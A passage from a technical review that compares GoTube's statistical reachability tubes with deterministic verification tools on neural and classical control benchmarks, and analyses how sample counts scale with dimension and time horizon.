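If an enclosure is not a ball, the n-th root compares equivalent radii, meaning the radii of balls with the same volumes. It doesn't measure shape. For example, suppose an ellipsoid in 12 dimensions has one half-axis of length 1 and eleven of length 0.5. The smallest ball around it has 2,048 times its volume and an equivalent radius 1.9 times as large, although both reach equally far along the longest axis. The ellipsoid is no better than the ball if the unsafe states lie in that direction, but if they lie along one of the shorter axes, the ball may cause a false alarm that the ellipsoid avoids.

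The papers also average the volume over the whole tube, so the widest part affects the average far more than the rest. In 12 dimensions, a ball with twice the radius adds 4,096 times as much to the average.

### Results on the seven systems

Each cell for a deterministic tool gives the average volume, followed in brackets by the equivalent radius relative to GoTube's at 99 percent confidence. A relative radius above 1 means GoTube's tube is tighter. The relative radius for LRT on the Van der Pol oscillator uses the volume from the 2020 paper.

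| System | LRT-NG | Flow* | CAPD | LRT | GoTube, 90% | GoTube, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brusselator | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ (1.32) | 9.8 × 10⁻⁵ (1.07) | 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ (2.05) | 6.1 × 10⁻⁴ (2.66) | 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Van der Pol | 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ (1.10) | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ (1.00) | 1.5 × 10⁻³ (2.07) | 3.7 × 10⁻³ (3.25) | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Robotarm | 7.9 × 10⁻¹¹ (0.75) | 8.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ (1.37) | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ (1.45) | failed | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
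| Dubins car | 0.131 (1.71) | 0.045 (1.20) | 0.118 (1.66) | 385 (24.6) | 0.025 | 0.026 |
| Cardiac cell | 3.7 × 10⁻⁹ (0.29) | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ (0.59) | 4.4 × 10⁻⁸ (1.01) | 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ (0.86) | 4.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| CartPole, LTC | 4.5 × 10⁻³³ (2.1) | failed | failed | failed | 2.6 × 10⁻³⁷ | 4.9 × 10⁻³⁷ |
| CartPole, CT-RNN | 3.9 × 10⁻²⁷ (3.5) | failed | failed | failed | 9.9 × 10⁻³⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻³³ |

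On the five classical systems, GoTube's advantage over the best deterministic tool is small. In radius, it is 7 percent on the Brusselator, zero on the Van der Pol oscillator and 20 percent on the Dubins car. The Brusselator result may reflect only a difference in shape, because Flow* starts from a box, and a square around a disc has the same area as a disc with a 13 percent larger radius.

GoTube's advantage is clearer on the two neural systems. LRT-NG was the only deterministic tool to finish on both, and its tube for the CT-RNN system has more than three million times the volume of GoTube's, which corresponds to 3.5 times the radius.

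### Why LRT-NG is tighter on two systems

On the cardiac cell, GoTube's tube has on average 11.6 times the volume of LRT-NG's deterministic tube. GoTube's tightness factor, μ = 1.1, accounts for a factor of at most 1.21. If both averages cover the same times, the shape of the enclosure must account for the remaining factor of at least 9.6. LRT-NG's ellipsoids can follow a thin reachable set, while GoTube's balls have to be as wide as the set is long.

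The area of the initial ball, 3.1 × 10⁻⁸, supports this explanation. LRT-NG's average area is about an eighth of that, while GoTube's is larger than the initial area. The flow evidently squeezes the set much more in one direction than in the other.

With round tubes, lowering μ can tighten GoTube's tube only toward the smallest enclosing ball, although the GoTube paper states that GoTube can reach any desired tightness if the user lowers μ and accepts a longer runtime. Even with μ very close to 1, GoTube's volume would be at least 9.6 times LRT-NG's on the cardiac cell and at least 2.2 times on the Robotarm, where LRT-NG's tube is a quarter narrower. A user who wants a tighter tube on these systems has to change the metric.

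The ranking on the cardiac cell also depends on the size of the initial ball. In the 2020 paper, LRT-NG had the tightest tube with an initial radius of 0.0001. With a radius of 0.001, LRT-NG's tube was the first to blow up, followed by CAPD's, while Flow* kept a tight tube up to the final time of 10.

### The Robotarm at different horizons and radii

The Robotarm result is an average over 40 seconds, but the first few seconds determine almost all of it. Gruenbacher and colleagues split the run into parts and also tried larger initial balls. All the GoTube tubes in this test have 99 percent confidence:

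| Initial radius | Period | LRT-NG volume | GoTube volume | LRT-NG's radius relative to GoTube's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0–3.5 s | 8.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.73 |
| 0.005 | 3.5–40 s | 3.1 × 10⁻¹² | 2.7 × 10⁻¹² | 1.04 |
| 0.005 | 10–40 s | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 2.8 |
| 0.05 | 0–2.5 s | 9.4 × 10⁻³ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 0–0.1 s | 2.26 | 0.45 | 1.5 |

LRT-NG has the smaller average over the 40-second run, although GoTube is tighter for most of it. This is because LRT-NG is tighter in the first 3.5 seconds, which contribute about 96 percent of its average and 99 percent of GoTube's.

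After 10 seconds, GoTube's set is tighter than LRT-NG's, but both are very small because the arm is settling at a resting position. The equivalent radii are 0.00014 for LRT-NG and 0.00005 for GoTube, both less than 3 percent of the initial radius, so few safety questions would depend on the difference.

The larger initial balls give stronger evidence for GoTube. With a radius of 0.05, LRT-NG's tube is nearly four times as wide as GoTube's over 2.5 seconds. The test with a radius of 0.5 lasts only a tenth of a second, during which the reachable set hardly changes size. The initial ball has a volume of 0.308, and increasing its radius by 10 percent multiplies this by 1.1⁴ to give 0.45, which matches GoTube's result. LRT-NG's equivalent radius is 65 percent larger than the initial radius.

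### Extending CartPole to ten seconds

The deterministic tools did worst when Gruenbacher and colleagues extended the two CartPole systems to 10 seconds. All four blew up with both controllers, while GoTube completed both runs at 95 percent confidence with μ = 1.1:

| Controller | GoTube, short horizon | GoTube, 10 s | Growth in equivalent radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT-RNN | 8.8 × 10⁻³⁴ (1 s) | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 15 times |
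| LTC | 4.9 × 10⁻³⁷ (0.35 s) | 8.7 × 10⁻²¹ | 23 times |

The volumes grow by 14 and 16 orders of magnitude, but the equivalent radii over 10 seconds are only 0.026 and 0.021, still more than 200 times the initial radius of 0.0001. The experiment doesn't show how much of this growth is in the reachable sets themselves and how much comes from enclosing thin sets in balls.

In the 2020 paper, neither of the deterministic tools, Flow* and CAPD, got beyond 0.135 seconds with the CT-RNN controller. With the LTC controller, Flow* blew up before 0.29 seconds and CAPD before 0.33. CAPD's tube had an average volume of 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁸ up to its failure, equivalent to a radius of 0.033, so it was wider on average over a third of a second than GoTube's was over ten seconds.

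Flow*, CAPD and LRT-NG also fail on simple systems. On the Brusselator, Flow*'s tube blew up before time 10, CAPD's at 19.1 and LRT-NG's at 22.6. For the Dubins car, GoTube produced a 40-second tube, twice as long as any of theirs.

### Whether the small tubes contain every trajectory

A smaller volume is an advantage only if the tube still contains the reachable set. The GoTube paper reports no test of this, such as counting how many new random trajectories stay inside a finished tube or searching for starting states whose trajectories leave it.

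The closest thing to a test is a plot of the Dubins car's tube with 100 trajectories. Even if all 100 were new random trajectories and stayed inside the tube, this would show with 99 percent confidence only that at most 4.5 percent of trajectories leave it. GoTube's stated confidence cannot replace a test, because the argument behind it has gaps.

The published volumes give some indirect evidence. On the LTC system, the volume at 99 percent confidence is 1.9 times the volume at 90 percent. Both runs used μ = 1.1, so if they also used the same time points, the volumes can differ only because the farthest samples do. The twelfth root of 1.9 is 1.054, so the 90 percent run underestimated the largest distance by at least 5 percent. Its tube extends only about 4 percent beyond the other run's farthest sample, and it is too small if the true maximum exceeds that sample by more than that.

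On the classical systems, the two confidence levels give almost identical volumes, so the search probably found nearly the same maximum both times. The agreement is reassuring for smooth systems with two to four variables, but two searches can both miss the same narrow peak.

The released code makes a proper test fairly easy because, according to the README by Gruenbacher and colleagues, it includes scripts that reproduce the published numbers. A user could run them and then apply the 459-trajectory held-out test to each tube. A second test could start from the farthest samples and follow the gradient of the distance, as SLR does, to look for trajectories that end even farther out. It is more likely to expose a tube that is slightly too small, because trajectories near the maximum distance can be rare in 12 dimensions.

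### How much runtime a tighter tube costs

To measure the trade-off between runtime and tightness, Gruenbacher and colleagues ran GoTube with various values of μ on three further neural models and lifted the one-hour limit. In the first model, a CT-RNN stabilises an unstable linear system, and in the second, one balances a pendulum. The third is a CT-RNN with 16 state variables, trained on data, and they wanted to check whether it had learned to oscillate. The horizon was 10 seconds for the first two models and 2 seconds for the third.

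In the plots, volume falls as runtime rises. The runtime axes extend to about 400 minutes for the linear system, 150 for the pendulum and 75 for the oscillating network. The volume axes extend to 400 times the smallest volume for the linear system and 80 times for the other two.

These curves look steeper in volume than in radius. In 16 dimensions, a tube with 80 times the volume is only 32 percent wider. A user of the third model can therefore avoid most of the runtime by accepting a tube about a third wider than the tightest one.

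The paper gives conflicting values for the third model's smallest volume: 2.1 × 10⁻³ in the text and 2.1 × 10⁻³⁸ in the plot's caption. These correspond to equivalent radii of 0.74 and 0.0048, which differ by a factor of about 150. The exponent in the text is probably missing its last digit. If the neurons follow the same equation as those of the CartPole controller in the 2020 paper, they stay between −1 and 1 once they are in that range, so a tube of radius 0.74 would barely narrow down their values. The relative volumes in the plot are correct either way, but the smaller volume is not safe to cite as evidence of tightness in 16 dimensions until someone reruns the model.

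The paper also describes this model as twice as complex as those LRT-NG can handle. It has twice as many neurons (16 instead of eight), but LRT-NG had already completed the quadcopter model, which has 17 state variables, though no neural network.

### An independent comparison from 2022

The GoTube experiments compared GoTube with four deterministic tools. *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, by a team at Vanderbilt University, added two more, JuliaReach and the team's own NNVODE. JuliaReach encloses trajectories with Taylor models, which are polynomials plus an interval for the remaining error. The team ran every tool on a desktop with an eight-core processor and 64 GB of memory, with a limit of two hours per run. GoTube's settings were μ = 1.5, γ = 0.01 and batches of 1,000.

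The table gives the runtimes in seconds for three of the systems in *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*:

| System | Initial radius | Horizon | GoTube | JuliaReach | NNVODE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear spiral, 2 variables | 0.01 | 10 s | 106.4 | 58.9 | 47.4 |
| Fixed-point attractor | 0.01 | 10 s | 140.2 | 28.4 | 7.5 |
| CartPole | 0.0001 | 2 s | 3,065.7 | 35.5 | 834.7 |

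Flow* timed out on all the nonlinear systems. On CartPole, which the team took from the LRT-NG paper, JuliaReach was 86 times as fast as GoTube, and its result was certain rather than statistical. Its horizon of 2 seconds is also longer than any deterministic tool had reached with either neural controller in 2020. The GoTube paper's claim that the best deterministic tools fail on such models was therefore true of the four tools it tested, but not of all the tools available soon afterwards.

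In most cases GoTube also computed the largest sets, and the gap grew with the complexity of the model. Some of the extra size is due to μ. At μ = 1.1, GoTube's tubes would have been about 27 percent narrower, which in 12 dimensions reduces the volume by a factor of 41, but the runs would have taken even longer. The hardware may also have put GoTube at a disadvantage, since the computer's description lists no graphics processor. The team also says it was not expert in every tool and tried only three to five combinations of settings per benchmark.

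GoTube returned no result for a linear version of the spiral, which Flow* completed in about four seconds. This is probably because GoTube's formula for the cap radius fails on linear models.

### Deterministic tools in 2024 to 2026

The annual ARCH competition compares tools that verify systems with neural-network controllers. Manzanas Lopez et al. (2024) list GoTube among five tools applied to 12 benchmarks, along with CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach and NNV. Some of the returning tools had become up to ten times as fast. Sasaki et al. (2026) cover CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach, but not GoTube, and its absence doesn't show how well it performs. The controllers in this category include ordinary feedforward networks, so the competition results provide little evidence about neural ODEs in particular.

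DiffReach, a deterministic method that Shen and Chou presented in May 2026, runs in JAX on a graphics processor, as GoTube does, but computes enclosures that hold with certainty. It uses Taylor models for the physics and CROWN for neural networks. CROWN bounds a network's output between two linear functions of its input. Earlier tools that combined the two typically lost the relations between coordinates by converting the Taylor model to a box before applying CROWN. DiffReach keeps these relations, which avoids one source of excess width. It also restricts the polynomials in its Taylor models to a fixed, mostly linear form, so storage grows only with the square of the number of variables.

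Shen and Chou tested DiffReach on a swarm of six quadrotors with 72 state variables. They perturbed each position and velocity by up to 0.05 and followed the swarm for 100 steps of 0.02 seconds. On an RTX 4090 graphics card, DiffReach took 0.2 seconds, while simulating 100,000 sampled trajectories took 2.2 seconds. In the position coordinates, the certain set was on average 1.37 times as wide as the set that the samples covered. The true reachable set is at least as wide as the sampled one, so the real excess was at most 37 percent on average. An excess of 37 percent in all 72 coordinates would multiply the volume by seven billion, so widths are more informative here.

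A planar robot arm with ten joints and 40 state variables was harder. After 100 steps of 0.01 seconds, DiffReach's bounds on the position of the arm's tip were 1.75 and 1.96 times as wide as the sampled ranges in the two directions. Splitting the initial set into 512 parts lowered these ratios to 1.53 and 1.44 and raised the runtime from 0.05 to 0.39 seconds.

Tubes still become loose over long horizons. Shen and Chou extended the runs of a quadrotor with a neural controller to five times their original length. The median volume rose from 1.9 to 18.6 times the sampled volume, excluding the 42 percent of runs that ended with infinite volumes. Splitting the initial set into eight parts reduced these figures to 6.2 times and 24 percent. Immrax, another deterministic tool in JAX, did much worse on a quadrotor without a neural controller, where up to 95 percent of its tubes reached infinite volume.

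Shen and Chou mention GoTube but did not run it, so we can't tell from their results which tool gives tighter tubes on the same model. They did not test the two CartPole systems over 10 seconds, and the Vanderbilt team stopped at 2 seconds. Comparing a current deterministic tool with GoTube where GoTube had its clearest advantage would require running DiffReach or JuliaReach on those two systems for the full 10 seconds.

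## How the cost grows with dimension and time horizon

The runtime of a sampled tube is roughly the work needed to integrate one trajectory with its sensitivity matrix, multiplied by the number of time steps and the number of samples. The first two factors grow modestly as models get larger and time horizons get longer. The number of samples can grow exponentially with the number of state variables and, in some models, with the time horizon.

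### Three costs that multiply

Integrating a trajectory with its sensitivity matrix takes roughly n + 1 times as much work as simulating the trajectory alone, so going from 8 to 16 variables raises this factor from 9 to 17. In very large models, memory runs out first. One sensitivity matrix for a system with 8,192 variables, such as the Gray-Scott reaction, takes up 537 megabytes in double precision. Methods with mass guarantees avoid this memory use.

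The number of time steps grows in proportion to the horizon because GoTube stores each trajectory and continues it from the last time point. Stiff models need more solver steps per second of simulated time, but this too only multiplies the runtime by a factor.

For a flow that stretches all distances equally, SLR's limit on the number of samples, N_max, rises from 320 million with 8 variables to 4.6 × 10¹⁶ with 16, at μ = 1.1 and 99 percent confidence. In the GoTube paper, Gruenbacher and colleagues acknowledge that dimension affects performance exponentially. They propose faster solvers, models with closed-form solutions and compressed networks, but these make each trajectory faster to compute without reducing the number of samples.

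They also conclude from their experiments that in high dimensions the excess width of deterministic tubes is a worse problem than the growing number of samples. But their largest model has 16 variables, and the runs do not show how much computation a valid guarantee would take. For 12 variables at the same settings, a coverage calculation with a single cap radius would require at least 4 trillion samples per time point. GoTube finished the 12-variable CartPole systems within an hour, so it must have stopped sampling far short of that number.

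### When a longer horizon needs more samples

In a table of 16 methods, Gruenbacher and colleagues mark only GoTube as able to handle an arbitrary time horizon. They base this on their observation that each time point after the first took roughly the same computing time, so runtime grew linearly. GoTube treats each time point separately, so overestimates do not accumulate, but this does not determine how many samples each time point needs.

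Exponential stretching alone does not increase the number of caps needed. If the flow multiplies all final distances by a further factor s, then the stretching factor λ, its rate of change Δλ and the gap μm̄ − d(x) are all multiplied by s. This factor cancels in the formula for the cap radius, so the caps stay the same size.

A linear model may stretch some directions more than others, which raises the number of samples needed, but only up to a limit. Let x₁ be the starting state's component along the most stretched direction, as a fraction of δ₀. The final distance is at least |x₁| times the true maximum m*, so a sample with |x₁| ≥ 1/μ always ends far enough out, however much the model stretches the other directions. With μ = 1.1, 15 samples are enough for 99 percent confidence for any linear model with two variables, at any time. With 16 variables, 10.6 million are enough.

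No such ceiling exists when the stretching differs between starting states. Consider the model

dx₁/dt = x₁(1 − x₁), dx₂/dt = −x₂, dx₃/dt = −x₃,

with an initial ball of radius 0.1 around (0.1, 0, 0). The ball just touches the origin, where the state never moves. Every other trajectory from the ball approaches (1, 0, 0). The central trajectory goes there too, so the distance from it is largest for the trajectory that stays at the origin, and m* tends to 1. At time 10, the stretching factor is about 22,000 at the origin but only 0.018 at x₁ = 0.05.

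The starting states that are still close to the origin at time t occupy a share of the surface that shrinks like e⁻ᵗ. The table gives the number of samples needed to hit this share with 99 percent probability at μ = 1.1, and the number that a valid coverage calculation would require, with one cap radius based on the largest stretching factor:

| Time | Share of the surface that is far enough out | Samples that are enough | Samples for valid caps |
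|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.32% | 1,457 | 456,000 |
| 10 | 0.0023% | 203,000 | 8.9 billion |
| 20 | 0.0000001% | 4.5 billion | 4.3 × 10¹⁸ |

With 2,000 samples, a typical run gives a large enough ball at time 5, but at time 10 the same samples give a ball of radius 0.43 when the required radius is 1.00.

This ball was placed to touch the resting point exactly, which most balls do not. The last column points to a more common problem. In a chaotic model, neighbouring trajectories separate exponentially but stay in a bounded region. The stretching factor keeps growing while m̄ cannot, so valid caps shrink exponentially. If the largest stretching factor grows like eᵗ in a model with three variables, the required number of samples grows by a factor of about 7 per unit of time. The GoTube paper describes the Dubins car's trajectories as chaotic.

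Constant runtime per time point can mean either that later times require no more samples than earlier ones, as in a linear model or one that a controller keeps stable, or that the stopping rule ends the search too early.

### Recovering the whole reachable set

In July 2026, Liu and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds on the number of samples needed for a related problem: recovering the entire reachable set at time T, including its shape, from the end states of random trajectories. They measure the error by the Hausdorff distance, which is the smallest r such that every point of the true set is within r of the estimate and vice versa. An estimate that misses a spike of length 0.5 has an error of about 0.5, however few trajectories end in the spike.

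The bounds rest on four assumptions:

- The initial set has the same volume as a ball of radius R.
- Its boundary has no sharp corners or thin spikes. More precisely, every point of the set belongs to a ball of radius r₀ that fits inside the set.
- The model has a Lipschitz constant L, so distances grow by at most a factor of e^(LT).
- The density of starting states is nowhere below a fraction ρ of the uniform density.

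An experiment by Liu and colleagues shows why the last assumption matters. They sampled points in a disc from three distributions, one uniform and two whose density falls to zero at the edge, and stretched the disc with a linear flow. After a million samples, the average error of one estimator was 0.007 for the uniform distribution, 0.06 for the one whose density falls more slowly and 0.18 for the one whose density falls faster.

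For the upper bound, they take any estimate that contains all the sampled end states. With probability at least 1 − δ, every reachable state is within r of the estimate if

N ≥ (1/ρ) · (4e^(LT)R/r)ⁿ · [n ln(8e^(LT)R/r) + ln(1/δ)].

The proof uses the same kind of covering argument as Lew and colleagues' proof for the padded convex hull. This argument bounds only the error from parts of the true set that the estimate misses. A full Hausdorff bound also requires a limit on how far the estimate extends beyond the true set, and that limit depends on the estimator.

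The lower bound applies to every estimator based on independent end states. If

N < ½ · (e^(LT)R/2r)ⁿ · ln(1/2δ),

then for some permitted initial set, model and distribution, the error exceeds r with probability greater than δ. The theorem also requires R ≥ 4r₀ and an r that is not too large compared with r₀. Take L = T = R = 1, r = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, with r₀ = 0.25 and uniform sampling. For two dimensions, e/0.2 is 13.59, its square is 184.7, and half of that times ln 10 gives 213. The same calculation for other dimensions gives:

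| State variables | Fewer samples than this fail in some case | This many always suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 213 | 160,000 |
| 4 | 39,300 | 3.4 billion |
| 6 | 7.3 million | 5.8 × 10¹³ |
| 8 | 1.3 billion | 9.0 × 10¹⁷ |

Doubling the horizon to T = 2 multiplies the lower bound by eⁿ, which is 7.4 in two dimensions and almost 3,000 in eight. Liu and colleagues describe the two bounds as matching up to logarithmic factors, which is true for a fixed dimension. But the ratio between them also contains a factor of 8ⁿ, and in eight dimensions they differ by a factor of almost 700 million.

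The proof of the lower bound uses two initial sets, each a ball with a small spherical hole in a different place. By time T, the flow has expanded both sets by a factor of e^(LT), and each hole has a radius slightly above 2r. The two reachable sets are then more than 2r apart, so no estimate can be within r of both. The samples can be used to identify the true set only if at least one of them lands where the other set has its hole. In the eight-dimensional example, each sample has about a one-in-a-billion chance of landing there.

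### A robot arm with four, six and eight state variables

Liu and colleagues also measured how the error falls in simulations of a robot arm with two, three or four links. Each link contributes an angle and a velocity, so the arms have 4, 6 and 8 state variables. The starting values vary by up to 0.1 in each variable, and a weak tracking controller steers the arm for one second. The estimate is the convex hull of up to 3,000 end states.

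They compared uniform sampling with the adversarial sampling of *Sampling-based Reachability Analysis*. The adversarial method draws random starting states and computes the centre and spread of their end states. It then shifts each starting state in the gradient direction that increases its end state's distance from the centre, relative to the spread. If a starting state leaves the initial set, the method projects it back. Every simulated end state stays in the estimate and counts towards the budget.

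If the error is proportional to a power of the number of samples, that power is the slope of a log-log plot. The table gives the fitted slopes and what they imply for halving the error:

| State variables | Slope, uniform | Samples to halve the error | Slope, adversarial | Samples to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.281 | 12 times as many | −0.354 | 7 times as many |
| 6 | −0.209 | 27 times as many | −0.270 | 13 times as many |
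| 8 | −0.166 | 65 times as many | −0.222 | 23 times as many |

With 3,000 samples, adversarial sampling lowered the error by 39 percent for the smallest arm and 31 percent for the largest. Uniform sampling would need about six times as many samples to match it in four dimensions and nine times as many in eight, based on the fitted slopes. With three samples or fewer, adversarial sampling was sometimes worse because it concentrated them in a few extreme directions.

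According to the paper's abstract, adversarial sampling improves the constants but not the scaling. The slopes do not quite support this, since they are steeper for adversarial sampling in every dimension tested. Both methods clearly get worse as the dimension rises, but three dimensions are too few to show how their exponents grow. The paper fits a three-parameter curve to each method's three slopes, and such a curve can pass almost exactly through any three falling values of this kind. The lower bound does not show how adversarial sampling scales either, because it covers only independent samples and adversarial sampling chooses new states based on earlier results.

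The error in this experiment grew slowly with the time horizon, whereas the bound grows exponentially. Liu and colleagues attribute the slow growth to the controller, which limits how much the set of states expands.

### Why the lower bound does not apply to GoTube

The two hard cases in the proof have the same model and differ only in their initial sets. Anyone who knew the initial set could multiply it by e^(LT) to get the exact answer without sampling. GoTube is given both the initial set, which is always a ball, and the model's equation. It also computes the sensitivity matrix at every sample and has to find only one radius rather than the shape of the whole reachable set. The 1.3 billion samples in eight dimensions are therefore not a limit on GoTube.

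A closer comparison comes from optimisation. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, study an algorithm that looks for the maximum of an unknown function f of d variables. It may choose each point after seeing the earlier values, and it knows a Lipschitz constant L. At the end, it must return a value and certify that the value is within ε of the maximum. They prove that the number of evaluations is, up to constants and a logarithm, the integral of

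1/(max f − f(x) + ε)ᵈ

over the domain. Points where f is far below its maximum add little, because a few evaluations rule out a large region around them. Points close to the maximum are expensive.

For a sampled tube, f is the final distance, defined on the surface of the initial ball, d is n − 1, and ε is roughly (μ − 1)m̄. The hardest case is a constant distance, which occurs under uniform expansion. The first sample already gives the right radius, but certifying it takes about (L/ε)ᵈ evaluations because any gap between samples could contain a narrow peak. A single rounded peak takes fewer evaluations, about ε^(−d/2) for small ε. With 16 state variables, halving ε multiplies the number of evaluations by about 180 for a rounded peak and about 33,000 for a constant distance.

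The lower bound of Bachoc and colleagues assumes that the algorithm is given only values of f. Providing derivatives too would not remove the hardest case, because a peak that fits between the samples changes neither the values nor the derivatives at those samples. Bachoc and colleagues also suggest that a certified algorithm cannot adapt to an unknown degree of smoothness. GoTube has the same difficulty when it estimates Δλ from samples.

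### Structure that lowers the cost

Proven contraction is the most useful kind of structure because it gives a tube that holds with certainty, without any sampling. If all trajectories approach each other at a rate of at least c, an initial ball of radius δ₀ shrinks to a radius of at most e^(−ct)δ₀ by time t. A CT-RNN with a constant input contracts if the Lipschitz constant of its network term is below 1/τ. With τ = 0.1 and a Lipschitz constant of 8, c is 10 − 8 = 2, and a ball of radius 0.1 shrinks to a radius of at most about 0.0135 by time 1.

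Random sampling can require more samples when only some directions contract. In the earlier 16-variable model, where fifteen coordinates shrink, this contraction raises the number of samples needed at μ = 1.1 from 1 to 10.6 million, although gradient climbs avoid most of the increase.

The time horizon matters less for recovering the whole set when the flow stretches in only a few directions. Liu and colleagues explain that for a single smooth model, the relevant factor is how much the flow expands volumes, which can be far below the worst case of e^(nLT). With eight variables, L = T = 1 and only one stretching direction, this factor is e ≈ 2.7 instead of about 3,000. The other factor, (R/r)ⁿ, remains, and is 100 million for R = 1 and r = 0.1.

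Smoothness reduces that second factor. *Convex Hulls of Reachable Sets* describes the sample spacing multiplied by the flow's Lipschitz constant as a "naive" error bound, and derives tighter bounds from the smooth boundary of the hull. On a circle of radius 1, for example, if the point midway between two neighbouring samples is a distance s from each, the hull misses it by only s²/2. An accuracy of 0.01 therefore allows s to be 0.14 instead of 0.01. On the seven-dimensional surface of a ball in eight dimensions, this reduces the number of points from around 10¹⁴ to around a million, ignoring constants. *Estimating the Convex Hull of the Image of a Set* (2023) gives error bounds of this kind for sets deformed by a smooth map. One of them requires Lipschitz constants for the map, its inverse and its derivative, so the user has to know more about the model than how much it can stretch distances.

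GoTube could also use smoothness to enlarge its caps, because the sensitivity matrix already supplies the gradient of the distance. The cap formula currently uses only the norm of that matrix, as if the distance rose at the greatest possible rate in every direction. Near a maximum, however, the distance is almost flat along the surface. If the user can prove that its second derivative along the surface never exceeds K, then the distance rises by at most ½Kr² within a radius r of a sample with zero gradient. The cap's radius is then √(2g/K), where g is the gap μm̄ − d(x). For uniform expansion with μ = 1.1 and K = λ/δ₀, the radius grows from 0.1δ₀ to 0.45δ₀, which reduces the number of samples in 16 dimensions from 4.6 × 10¹⁶ to about 12 million.

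Gradient climbs and adversarial sampling need no such constant, but they only help find the maximum and do not certify it. GoTube could climb from its farthest samples before fixing each radius, which would make the tube more reliable with little extra computation. As in SLR, the end points of the climbs would not count towards the coverage probability. *Sampling-based Reachability Analysis* likewise proves only that the hull of its random samples converges as their number grows, and gives no rate. On a spacecraft model with 13 state variables, it used 100 random samples and a single gradient step, because further steps helped less and less.
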